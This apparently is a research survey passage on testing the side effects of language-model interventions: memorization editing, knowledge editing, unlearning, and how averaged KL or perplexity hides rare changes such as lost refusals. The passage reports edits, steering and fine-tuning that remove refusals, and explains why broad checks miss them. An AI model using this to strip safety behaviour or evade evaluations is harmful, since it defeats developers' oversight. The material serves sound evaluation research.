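*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested generic text alongside a more local check. Its method, Output Vector Editing (OVE), is meant to stop a model from reciting a memorized passage. OVE finds neurons that promote a particular token in the passage, then changes what those neurons add to the model's internal state so that the token becomes less likely. The main version makes at most five updates per passage, and a stronger version makes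 up to twenty.

The main experiment suppressed 634 passages in OLMo-7B one at a time, restoring the original weights in between. Hakimi and colleagues looked for side effects in four ways:

- Same-target controls are other sentences in which the next token is one that the edit suppresses. The score is the share of these tokens that the original model predicted correctly and the edited model gets wrong.
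- Random contexts are positions in text sampled without regard to the suppressed tokens. The score is the average KL over the next token, with the original model first.
- WikiText-103 likelihood is the change in average negative log-probability per token on 100 passages.
- The tasks are two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, and a set of factual questions from Wikidata, with 200 items from each.

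The table compares OVE with REVS, an earlier editing method that makes hundreds of smaller updates per passage, and with a steering vector.

| Intervention on OLMo-7B | Same-target predictions lost | KL on random contexts | WikiText change | Largest task change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVE, up to 5 updates | 19.3% | 0.0004 | +0.0012 | −0.34 |
| OVE, up to 20 updates | 53.3% | 0.0023 | +0.0051 | −0.55 |
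| REVS | 4.1% | 0.0001 | +0.0020 | −0.20 |
| Steering vector | 7.8% | 0.0682 | +0.0582 | −1.50 |

All four checks show more harm after twenty updates than after five, but they differ greatly in how much. With twenty updates, the model lost more than half of its correct same-target predictions, while its perplexity on WikiText rose by about 0.5%. A tester who saw only the last three columns would have judged the edit nearly harmless.

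The interventions also rank differently depending on the check. Five-update OVE looks better than REVS on WikiText but loses almost five times as many same-target predictions. Steering made small changes in almost every context, whereas OVE's large changes were limited to a few. The steering vector loses fewer same-target predictions than either version of OVE, yet its KL on random contexts is about 160 times that of the five-update version.

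The same-target sentences for OLMo-7B came from Dolma, the corpus of ordinary text on which the model was trained. The damage was therefore present in generic text, but random sampling rarely selected the passages that showed it. A tester who knows which tokens an edit targets can search an ordinary corpus for them, which takes little more work than drawing passages at random.

The broad checks agree much better when the damage is broad. On Llama-2-7B, with settings carried over from another model, REVS had a KL of 1.06 on random contexts, WikiText perplexity more than doubled, and scores on the three tasks fell by 4 to 9 points. But the checks don't always agree. In SmolLM-360M, OVE with twenty updates raised WikiText perplexity by about 11%, while both multiple-choice scores rose by about half a point.

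Hakimi and colleagues also suppressed 100 passages in OLMo-7B without restoring the weights. With up to five updates per passage, WikiText perplexity rose from 16.6 to 17.9 after 50 passages and to an average of 69.5 after 100. The order of the edits made a large difference. Suppressing the same 100 passages in three different orders raised perplexity by 1.5, 49 and 108.

With up to twenty updates, the worst order raised perplexity to 764 and cut the HellaSwag score by 38.5 points. That model would have stayed under a fixed threshold of 1,000, even though its perplexity was 46 times the original. A threshold should therefore be a multiple of the original model's perplexity on the same text. Even then, small differences in perplexity are hard to interpret. In one run, REVS raised perplexity by 2.5 and lowered the HellaSwag score by one point, while five-update OVE raised perplexity by 1.5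 and lowered the score by 4.5 points.

### When the same text is both constraint and test

Many interventions already use generic text to limit their own side effects. The vectors $k_j$ in MEMIT's penalty typically come from a corpus such as Wikipedia, as Liu and colleagues note. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $K$, the penalty becomes

$$\sum_j \|\Delta k_j\|^2 = \text{tr}\left(\Delta\, K K^T \Delta^T\right)$$

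The matrix $KK^T$ measures how strongly Wikipedia text activates each direction. If the squared activation along one direction is a thousandth of that along another, MEMIT penalizes the same change a thousandth as much along the first. MEMIT can therefore change the model most freely along the directions that Wikipedia text activates least.

AlphaEdit instead projects the update onto the null space of the preserved vectors, which is the set of directions they do not use, so that ideally

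$$\Delta K = 0$$

The edit doesn't change the matrix's output for any linear combination of the preserved vectors, so it can affect only inputs with a component outside their span. Testing on text similar to the text those vectors came from therefore mainly confirms that the projection worked, although in practice the null space is only approximate.

In unlearning, the retain set does the same job. RMU's retain set was WikiText, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) combines WikiText with harmless text close to the forget set. General text seems easy to protect. *RA²* (2026) cut its retain set from 500 WikiText examples to 25 while keeping the number of training presentations the same, and the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 56.6% to 56.0%. The score on questions adjacent to the forgotten material ranged from 42% to 52% across the subsets, with no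 steady trend. If 25 examples are enough to preserve a broad score, that score is weak evidence that the retain set covered what matters.

Testing on the protected text understates collateral effects because the intervention has already minimized the quantity being measured. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) found that models appeared to forget and retain well on a benchmark that tests retention on its own training examples, but did worse on a new benchmark with separate retention questions. In *CLUE* (2025), MMLU scores were highest when MMLU was the retain set. When seven other tasks were the retain set, the MMLU score was lower but general performance was at least as good, so a tester who looked only at MMLU would have preferred the wrong retain set.

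*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) limited the retain set used in training to social science questions. Most of the competing methods then lost about 0.15 in accuracy on the retention tests.

Testing on held-back passages from the same corpus catches a model that has fitted particular passages, but the held-back passages activate much the same directions as the protected ones. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, found that different random subsets of 10,000 texts from the Pile gave very similar KL estimates. They did not examine the effect of using other kinds of text. More text from the same source makes the estimate more precise but provides no information about other kinds of text, so the test set should come from a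 different source than the text used for the constraint.

The reference should also include prompts that mix protected and forgotten material. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built an unlearning benchmark, BLUR, that puts a question about Harry Potter, the forgotten subject, before one about another fantasy series. Unlearned models gave much less correct information about the other series than when asked about it alone. BLUR also replaces wrong options in multiple-choice questions with terms from the forgotten material, such as a virology term in an algebra problem. Although the right answer stays the same, some unlearned models then answered incorrectly or at random. Separate forget and retain sets contain no such prompts. Even WikiText need not be neutral, since *PreUnlearn* (2026) takes its forget sets from WikiText-103 and compares perplexity at several distances from them.

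### Raw text and chat prompts

People mostly use language models through a chat format, with special markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Models learn this format in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gave chat-formatted prompts to the version of Qwen3-1.7B without post-training, the model produced gibberish. A Wikipedia passage contains none of these markers, so a test on raw text leaves out the setting where the model is normally used.

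Raw text can also be a strange input for a chat model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that Gemma 7B's average loss (negative log-probability per token) was 5.98 on the Pile, a perplexity of nearly 400, but only 0.20 on its own answers.

The same study compared three interventions that stop Llama-3-8B-Instruct from refusing harmful requests. It measured loss on the Pile without the chat format, on Alpaca's stored answers with it, and on the original model's own answers to Alpaca instructions.

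| Intervention | Refusal rate | Loss on the Pile | Loss on Alpaca answers | Loss on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 2.348 | 1.912 | 0.195 |
| Weight edit | 1% | 2.362 | 1.944 | 0.213 |
| Steering vector | 1% | 2.469 | 1.912 | 0.441 |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 2.382 | 1.626 | 0.273 |

The weight edit removed nearly all refusals but raised perplexity on the Pile by only about 1.4%. Loss on the Alpaca answers was no better as a warning, since it didn't change under steering and fell after fine-tuning, possibly because the fine-tuning data resembled Alpaca's style. Only loss on the model's own answers clearly rose under both steering and fine-tuning, and the weight edit raised it by just 0.018. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also measures loss on both the Pile and the model's own replies to Alpaca instructions, which is a sensible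 minimum for a chat model.

These figures are losses, and KL can be larger than a small change in loss suggests. There is little direct evidence on KL. Cristofano (2026), in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, reports two edits that both cut one model's refusal rate from 84% to zero, with average KL on WikiText-2 of 0.044 for one and 2.088 for the other. If that result holds more widely, KL on raw text is almost useless for telling whether refusal has survived. But it comes from a single preprint that measured KL only at the first generated token, and both edits were designed to remove refusal. It is still largely unknown how KL on raw text responds when an unrelated edit accidentally weakens refusal.

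Other evidence makes a weak response plausible. Xiong and colleagues found that KL in steered models is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) found the same pattern on harmful requests after two common kinds of safety training, and *SafeCOMM* (2025) found it on such requests after fine-tuning for telecommunications. Encyclopedia prose has few positions that resemble the start of a reply to a harmful request, so a change confined to those positions would barely affect the average KL.

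KL on raw text is also a poor guide to how much a model's behavior has changed overall. Kishino and colleagues compared 66 fine-tuned models with the models they came from and got a median KL of 0.40 bits per byte on the Pile. Storing a model's weights at 8-bit precision gave a slightly higher median, 0.44, even though fine-tuning can teach a model to follow instructions or to refuse requests.

Important changes may not stand out even with chat prompts. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) used KL scaled by the models' uncertainty to find the tokens where two models disagreed most in replies to real user prompts from WildChat. Its examples were differences in formatting. One model wrote headings where the other used bold type, and one put formulas on separate lines where the other kept them in the text. The method did not find more interesting differences in behavior.

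## How averages hide changes in rare contexts

Collecting more prompts may not reveal a change that affects only harmful requests. A big enough random sample will contain some of these requests, but averaging over the sample turns a large change on a few prompts into a tiny number, which ordinary variation on the other prompts can easily exceed.

### Dilution over prompts

Let $S$ be a stratum, meaning a named part of the reference distribution such as harmful requests, and let $p$ be its share of the prompts. If $L_S$ is the average distance inside $S$ and $L_{\text{rest}}$ the average everywhere else, the overall average is

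$$L = p\,L_S + (1-p)\,L_{\text{rest}}$$

KL and counts of changed answers are never negative, so $L$ is at least $p\,L_S$, and therefore

$$L_S \le \frac{L}{p}$$

A small overall average guarantees nothing stronger than this about $S$.

Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is a harmful request, and that an intervention raises the model's rate of compliance with such requests from 1% to 60%. If each reply counts simply as compliance or refusal, the KL with the original model first is

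$$0.01\,\log\frac{0.01}{0.60} + 0.99\,\log\frac{0.99}{0.40} \approx 0.86 \text{ nats}$$

This adds about 0.00009 nats to the overall average. A tester who accepts any average up to 0.01 nats permits up to 100 nats inside the stratum. Even a rise from 1% to 99% compliance comes to only 4.5 nats there, so the threshold would not exclude it. To exclude the rise to 60%, the tester would have to require an average below 0.00009 nats, but even the gentlest edits that Hakimi and colleagues tested on OLMo-7B averaged 0.0001 nats on random contexts.

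The KL of whole replies is at least as large as the KL of this two-way choice. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, split it into parts, with the original model second. With the original model first, and $q$ for its compliance rate, the same rule gives

$$D_{\text{reply}} = D_{\text{choice}} + q\,K_{\text{comply}} + (1-q)\,K_{\text{refuse}}$$

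Here $K_{\text{comply}}$ and $K_{\text{refuse}}$ are the KL among compliant replies and among refusals. A model that refuses as often as before but in different words has a large $K_{\text{refuse}}$ and a $D_{\text{choice}}$ of zero. Whole-reply KL can therefore be high inside the stratum even when safety hasn't changed.

For measures that can be negative, such as a change in accuracy, even the bound $L/p$ fails, because gains elsewhere can cancel the losses. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested a 27-billion-parameter model before and after storing its weights at about 4 bits each. On 31,275 questions, the compressed model got only six fewer right, but 436 answers got worse and 430 got better. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* describes a related problem. Steering fine-tuned models against social stereotypes mostly suppressed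 unrelated outputs, and aggregate scores masked this.

### Dilution over tokens

Many KL tests also average over the tokens of a reply, which dilutes the change a second time. Suppose the replies in the example are 200 tokens long, the first few tokens decide whether the model refuses, and both models continue in the same way after that. The 0.86 nats then average 0.0043 per token. Multiplying by the share of harmful requests reduces this to 0.0000004. If the tester pools the tokens of all replies, longer replies also count more, so a 50-token refusal gets a tenth of the weight of a 500-token essay.

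The idea that a few tokens decide whether a model complies with a harmful request comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They measured the KL divergence between the base and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, and found that it was much higher at the first few tokens than later. When they forced the base Llama model to begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

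In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3-0.6B. On 500 harmful prompts, they compared the model with a copy that also received safety instructions. KL between the two spiked within the first ten tokens and decayed after the thirtieth. This comparison measures the effect of instructions, which may differ from the effect of training.

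Other kinds of safety training act later in the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages, and suppression of unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100 was 2.7 times as strong as after standard training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports high KL throughout the reply. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model learned to assess a request before answering, and the divergence peaked near the token that carried its decision. For models that reason before answering, the critical point can come very late. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in poorly aligned reasoning models, the internal signal for refusal dropped in the last few tokens of the reasoning.

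A tester who looks only at the first ten tokens would therefore miss some failures. Plotting KL against position shows where the change is. Adding up KL over the reply avoids dividing by 200, but it also adds up harmless variation. At 0.005 nats each, the other 199 tokens add about 1 nat, which is more than the loss of refusals adds. Sorting whole replies into compliance and refusal avoids both problems, but the tester has to sample and judge replies.

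### How many prompts it takes

A million random prompts would contain about 100 harmful requests. Ten thousand would contain one on average, with a 37% chance of none.

Sampling directly from harmful requests requires far fewer prompts. If compliance has risen to 60%, ten harmful requests have a 99.99% chance of producing at least one compliant reply. A tester sampling at random would need about 100,000 prompts to collect ten harmful requests.

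Rarer failures take more trials even inside the stratum. If a failure has probability $r$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{-\log 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Zero failures in 100 trials therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure. Blagojevich and Sunderland use a two-sided interval, which gives an upper limit of about $3.7/n$, so they report 0.15% for zero events in 2,400, while the one-sided rule gives 0.125%.

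Reichherzer and colleagues write that "zero is not a rate". In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Typically, neither the original nor the fine-tuned model failed in 2,000 replies each, so it took a few hundred thousand replies to find out whether fine-tuning had made failures rarer or more common.

Observing zero failures also causes problems when testers forecast failures in real use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts failures by multiplying the measured failure rate by the number of queries. After no failures in 1,000 trials, the forecast for a million queries is zero, but the upper bound from the $3/n$ rule is 3,000 failures. Estimating a rare rate takes more runs than bounding it. By the calculation in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim,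 Gu and colleagues, 2026), it takes about 10 million runs to measure a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of its value.

The $3/n$ bound applies to the average over the population the trials come from, and failures tend to cluster. Kim and colleagues found that 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on one word problem about juggling occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Similarly, 300 harmful requests without a failure are compatible with a type of request that makes up 1% of the stratum and fails every time. Repeating one request 300 times would be worse, because the bound would then cover only that request.

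### A quota for each stratum

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of prompts from each stratum in advance and report every stratum separately. With 300 prompts from each, zero failures bounds each stratum's rate at about 1%, however rare the stratum is in normal use. A tester who also wants the average over normal use can recover it by weighting each stratum's result by its share:

$$L = \sum_s p_s L_s$$

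Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) show how much separate reporting can matter in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. Their method divides prompts into groups and has one language model describe how the original and changed models' replies differ in each group. A second language model then tries to use that description to tell the two models apart on new prompts. When they tested a version of Llama-2-7B that had unlearned Harry Potter, they confirmed no differences in 135 groups of prompts about personality and values, but an average of ten in 50 groups of prompts that asked for continuations, often about people. The changed model often left blanks or assigned people the wrong roles in these continuations.

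The results for ten ROME edits also depended on the prompts. The method confirmed differences in about 30% of the personality groups and 75% of the continuation groups.

Quotas work only for strata the tester has thought of, and the average within each stratum can still hide a rare failure. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss rare or adversarial failures because it uses typical replies. For a simple linear model, Dolgova and Stich prove that the extra error from gradient ascent grows roughly with the square of an example's similarity to the deleted one. This suggests that testers could also divide the retained data into bands of similarity instead of topics.

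Reporting many strata also raises the chance of a false alarm. With twenty strata and a 5% error rate in each, an intervention that changes nothing has a 64% chance of failing in at least one stratum. For twenty zero-failure bounds to all hold with 95% confidence, each bound has to be about $6/n$ instead of $3/n$.

### Tail measures and every-prompt limits

If the tester can't name the stratum, they can look at the prompts that changed most. The 99th percentile is the distance that only 1% of prompts exceed, and the mean of the worst 1% is the average distance for those prompts. The table shows these measures for the earlier example, assuming for simplicity that only harmful requests change, each by 0.86 nats.

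| Measure | Value (nats) |
|---|---|
| Mean over all prompts | 0.00009 |
| 99th percentile | 0 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 0.0086 |
| Mean of the worst 0.01% | 0.86 |
| Mean over harmful requests | 0.86 |

The 99th percentile doesn't change, because harmful requests make up far less than 1% of prompts. The mean of the worst 1% is a hundred times the ordinary mean, but still only a hundredth of the mean change among harmful requests. Tail measures work well only if the tail is about as small as the affected stratum, and measuring a tail that small requires an enormous sample. The harmful changes must also be among the largest distances. A formatting change can easily produce a higher KL than a lost refusal, and if such changes filled the tail, they would hide the harmful ones.

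The strictest rule in this family sets a limit that every prompt must meet. Zhang compared it with a limit on the mean, using 32 MMLU questions and a KL threshold of 0.001 nats. A mean limit at that value lets one question reach 0.032 nats if the other 31 don't change. When Zhang used one method to steer Qwen3-1.7B's refusals, the mean KL over eight runs was 0.00108 nats. Four runs met the mean limit, but only two met the limit on every question.

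Requiring every tested prompt to stay within a limit keeps an average from hiding a large change on one of them, but it gives little information about untested prompts. If 32 random prompts all pass, about 9% of the population could still exceed the limit. A test made up only of exam questions, however many, wouldn't reveal that the model had stopped refusing requests it should refuse. The rule also gets stricter as the test grows. An intervention that harmlessly exceeds the limit on 1% of prompts has a 72% chance of passing with 32 prompts and almost none with 1,000. A developer could therefore help an intervention pass by testing fewer prompts, so the rule has to specify the number.

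### Extrapolating to rarer events

Some methods estimate failures too rare to appear in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a prompt can have a small chance of producing a harmful reply even if every sampled reply is a refusal. For each prompt they estimate that probability, $P$, and convert it to a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log P)$$

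For many distributions, the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds rises roughly linearly with $\log n$. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger $n$.

Suppose, for instance, that one prompt in 100 has a harmful-reply probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. Between these two points, $-\log P$ falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. On a straight line it falls by a third again with every further tenfold increase in prompts:

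| Share of prompts | Their probability of a harmful reply exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13% |

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability of an unwanted output on the worst of as many as 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A tester could make this forecast before and after an intervention to see whether it made the worst prompts worse.

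The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt to the model. It also can't make up for a stratum missing from the sample. A sample of 1,000 generic prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of the harmful requests in the running example, in which case the fitted line would not reflect them. The forecast should therefore start from prompts inside the stratum.

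ALE, the method of Reichherzer and colleagues, extrapolates between models instead of between prompts. It takes a base model and a fine-tuned version in which some failure has become rare, and computes how fine-tuning changed each token's log-probability. It then shifts the fine-tuned model in the opposite direction until failures are common enough to count, and uses the token probabilities of those failures to estimate how quickly the failure rate falls as the shift is reduced. With about 1,000 judged replies, ALE can estimate rates down to about one in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes steadily with the size of the shift. To study a side effect, a tester would have to amplify the intervention, and the side effect might not grow as steadily as the failures in these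 experiments.

Importance sampling changes which prompts the tester draws. Kim and colleagues filled templates for math problems with different names and numbers, learned which values led to failures, and sampled those values more often. If $P(z)$ is the normal probability of a prompt $z$ and $Q(z)$ is its probability under the new sampling, the tester weights each failure by $P(z)/Q(z)$ to correct for the oversampling. This method cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156. The estimate is unbiased only if $Q$ gives nonzero probability to every prompt that can fail. If the first batch contains no failures, the procedure has nothing to learn from and keeps sampling as before.

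Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the model under test instead of learning a new distribution. They periodically shift effort toward partly written replies whose internal activations suggest a coming failure. The method assumes that the activations give some warning. Such methods matter most for the rates that *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where ordinary sampling is impractical.

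### Comparing the original model with itself

When replies are sampled, some will differ even between two runs of the original model. If the model complies with a certain kind of borderline request 10% of the time, two independent replies will disagree on 18% of such requests ($2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9$). If an edit doubles compliance to 20%, the original and edited models will disagree on 26%. The tester needs to know that the noise floor is 18% to interpret the 26%.

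Noise floors can be high in practice. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) includes ten pairs of runs, each of which sent the same 100 queries to the same undefended model twice. Between 0 and 28 of the 100 safety verdicts flipped per pair, and the overall rate of successful attacks moved by up to seven percentage points. Some of this noise comes from the judge, because three to seven verdicts changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite even though it gave identical replies in both runs.

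Always taking the most likely answer reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted servers, switched software and changed how many requests ran together, without altering the model's weights. These changes flipped between 0% and 0.92% of 2,400 decisions. When they compressed the model, the flips were concentrated on questions where the original model was already unsure. If flips between reruns follow the same pattern, a noise floor measured on easy questions will be too low for borderline requests, so each stratum needs its own noise floor.

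Blagojevich and Sunderland also cite Lu and Ni (2026), who changed the order of a serving engine's arithmetic and found a noise floor of 0.17 to 0.22 nats per reply. In the running example, the lost refusals measure 0.86 nats within their own stratum, which would be well above that floor. They add only 0.00009 nats to the overall average, about two thousand times less than the floor.

Noise most affects tail measures and limits that every prompt must meet, because the largest of many noisy distances grows with the number of prompts. Some prompts land in the worst 1% by chance, and scoring them again with fresh replies will usually lower their average distance. Before setting a limit that every prompt must meet, a tester should check how often the original model passes when compared with itself, using the same prompts and the same number of replies.

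## Facts near an edited fact

For a knowledge edit, testers can identify one stratum in advance, the facts closest to the edited one. They usually test an edit's specificity with neighborhood prompts, which are questions about such facts. The results depend heavily on how they define closeness.

### How CounterFact picks its neighbors

CounterFact contains 21,919 false edits, each with its own test prompts. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, reprint one record, which changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. To find neighbors, CounterFact keeps the relation (mother tongue) and the old answer (French) and looks for other subjects that fit both. The record has ten neighborhood prompts about eight people, including:

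- "The mother tongue of Léon Blum is"
- "The native language of Montesquieu is"
- "Maurice Genevoix, speaker of"

The answer to all ten prompts should still be French after the edit. The score is the share of prompts on which the edited model assigns a higher probability to French than to English. Liu and colleagues' objection to stored answers applies here too, since GPT-J fails 17% of these comparisons before any edit.

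None of the ten prompts covers any other fact about Darrieux, such as her profession. For the zelparine edit, a test built this way would cover other drugs with a maximum dose of 40 mg, but not whether zelparine is safe during pregnancy.

### Putting the edited fact in the prompt

ROME and MEMIT did well on this test, but Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues showed that the scores were misleading. In one example, a ROME edit changed the Louvre's location to Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The researchers call such edits "loud facts". CounterFact could not detect them because its neighborhood prompts never mention the edited subject.

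CounterFact+ puts the edited statement before each neighborhood prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The benchmark also adds neighborhood KL, the KL divergence between the original and edited models on neighborhood prompts, with the original model as the first argument. The table gives the published results for GPT-J. FT-L is a simple baseline that fine-tunes one layer and limits how far each weight can move.

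| Model | Old answer preferred, CounterFact | Old answer preferred, CounterFact+ | Published KL, CounterFact | Published KL, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% | 0 | 0 |
| FT-L | 79% | 54% | 0.0000032 | 0.0000052 |
| ROME | 79% | 33% | 0.0000035 | 0.000018 |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% | 0.0000009 | 0.0000099 |

On the old test, models edited with ROME scored 4 points below the unedited model, and those edited with MEMIT scored 1 point below. On the new test, the gaps were 30 and 23 points. FT-L also replaced MEMIT as the best method, although FT-L is worse at carrying an edit over to paraphrases.

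The added sentence is a confound, because a model is more likely to output "English" when the word is already in its prompt. This probably explains why the unedited model also lost 20 points. The right comparison is therefore with the unedited model on the same prompts, and ROME and MEMIT do badly on that comparison too. The prompts are also fairly realistic, since someone who asks a medical assistant about zelparine and then about a second drug has put the edited subject into the context of the second question.

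The KL values agree with the scores about the direction of the change, rising about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT. But they are far too small to be in nats. On CounterFact+, the unedited model gave the old answer 0.11 more probability than the new one on average, while the ROME-edited model gave it 0.12 less. If the answers are single tokens, a shift of 0.23 requires an average total variation distance (half the summed absolute differences in probability) of at least 0.115. Pinsker's inequality then gives

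$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \ge 2\,\mathrm{TV}^2 \approx 0.026 \text{ nats}$$

This is more than a thousand times the published 0.000018. The code probably averaged over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens instead of summing. If so, the true values would be about 0.9 nats for ROME and 0.5 for MEMIT. Such an error would not change the ratios, but the published values are unsuitable for setting a threshold.

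Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues acknowledge that they found the problem by inspecting examples by hand, which does not scale. They also did not test multi-turn conversations or several edits at once.

### What later tests found

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, repeated the comparison on larger models and added prompts about other facts concerning the edited subject. For example, after editing the Eiffel Tower's location, they asked the model for the tower's color. They made 1,683 edits one at a time. The table shows how often each model ranked the true answer above the one introduced by the edit.

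| Model | Edit | Other subjects | Other subjects, edited statement first | Same subject, other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | None | 82% | 62% | 80% |
| GPT-J (6B) | ROME | 80% | 30% | 12% |
| GPT-J (6B) | MEMIT | 81% | 38% | 26% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 87% | 64% | 93% |
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 82% | 52% | 29% |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 83% | 31% | 17% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | None | 81% | 58% | 84% |
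| GPT-NeoX (20B) | ROME | 73% | 9% | 15% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | MEMIT | 77% | 16% | 35% |

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had seen tentative signs that edits have weaker side effects in larger models. But GPT-NeoX, the largest model here, has the lowest scores when the edited statement comes first.

In all six edited rows, the same-subject score fell the most relative to the unedited model. An edited model may well answer "New York" when asked for the Eiffel Tower's color. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the new answer had an average probability of 48.4% on such prompts, and the correct answer had 3.3%. An editing method can succeed on the edit and its paraphrases by producing the new answer whenever the subject appears. Wang and colleagues point out that this shortcut raises the usual scores.

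They trace much of the problem to attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. After an edit, some attention heads put too much weight on the edited subject when the model predicts the next token. Copying the original model's attention weights into ten consecutive layers of the edited model cut the new answer's probability by 54% in one test and 90% in the other. This copying requires running the original model too, so they developed a penalty that discourages excessive attention during editing. With ROME on GPT-J, the penalty raised the same-subject score from 12% to 28% and the score on prompts preceded by the edited statement from 30% to 49%. The score on plain neighborhood prompts rose by less than one point, so a developer using only those prompts would have seen almost no benefit.

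Plain neighborhood prompts become a much harder test after thousands of edits, especially when the tester checks whether the model's own predictions survive. Jeong and colleagues compared several methods after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Original predictions kept | KL on answers (nats) | Average on five general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100% | 0 | 62.1 |
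| ROME | 1.0% | 13.9 | 17.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 15.8% | 4.8 | 25.5 |
| UltraEdit | 6.4% | 4.5 | 60.8 |
| KLOD | 44.8% | 1.1 | 60.8 |

A KL of 13.9 nats means that the tokens to which the original model gave high probability became about a million times less likely in geometric mean. UltraEdit lowered the benchmark average by only 1.3 points but kept just 6.4% of the original predictions on the neighborhood facts. KLOD, the best of these methods, kept only 29% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

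### Same subject or same relation

It is hard to know every fact a real model has learned and which of them an edit should change. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* by inventing the facts. They generated random graphs of 200 entities and 50 relations, trained small GPT-2-style models on the graphs' facts until the models answered about 99% correctly, and then applied ROME. No fact in a random graph implies another, so an edit should leave every other answer unchanged.

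One kind of graph spread its facts evenly over the entities, while the other had a few entities with many facts, as real-world knowledge tends to. The table covers facts that share the edited fact's subject.

| Graph | Layers in model | Original answer kept | Old answer preferred to new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 6 | 57% | 77% |
| Even | 12 | 40% | 90% |
| Even | 24 | 36% | 84% |
| Hubs | 6 | 48% | 83% |
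| Hubs | 12 | 25% | 82% |
| Hubs | 24 | 17% | 49% |

Facts with the same relation as the edited fact but a different subject kept their answers at least 99% of the time in every model. CounterFact's neighborhood prompts are all of this kind. The synthetic result may overstate how often such facts survive an edit, because CounterFact's prompts use similar people, while the entities in a random graph need not resemble one another.

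Preference scores again missed most of the damage. In the 12-layer model with hubs, the old answer scored higher than the new one on 82% of same-subject facts, but the model still gave the old answer for only 25% of them.

ROME's formula helps explain the pattern. For an input $k$, the edit changes the matrix's output by

$$(\hat{W} - W)k = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T k$$

The change is large when $k$ resembles the edited subject's vector $k_*$, as measured by $C^{-1}$. ROME looks up facts by subject, so other facts about that subject tend to produce a similar $k$. In the 6-layer model with evenly spread facts, Takahashi and colleagues measured an average change of 19.2 for same-subject facts and 3.8 for same-relation facts. In the 24-layer model with hubs, the averages were 5.9 for same-subject facts and 4.7 for same-relation facts, but only 17% of same-subject answers survived, compared with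 almost all same-relation answers. The average size of the change at this matrix therefore cannot fully explain the difference in survival.

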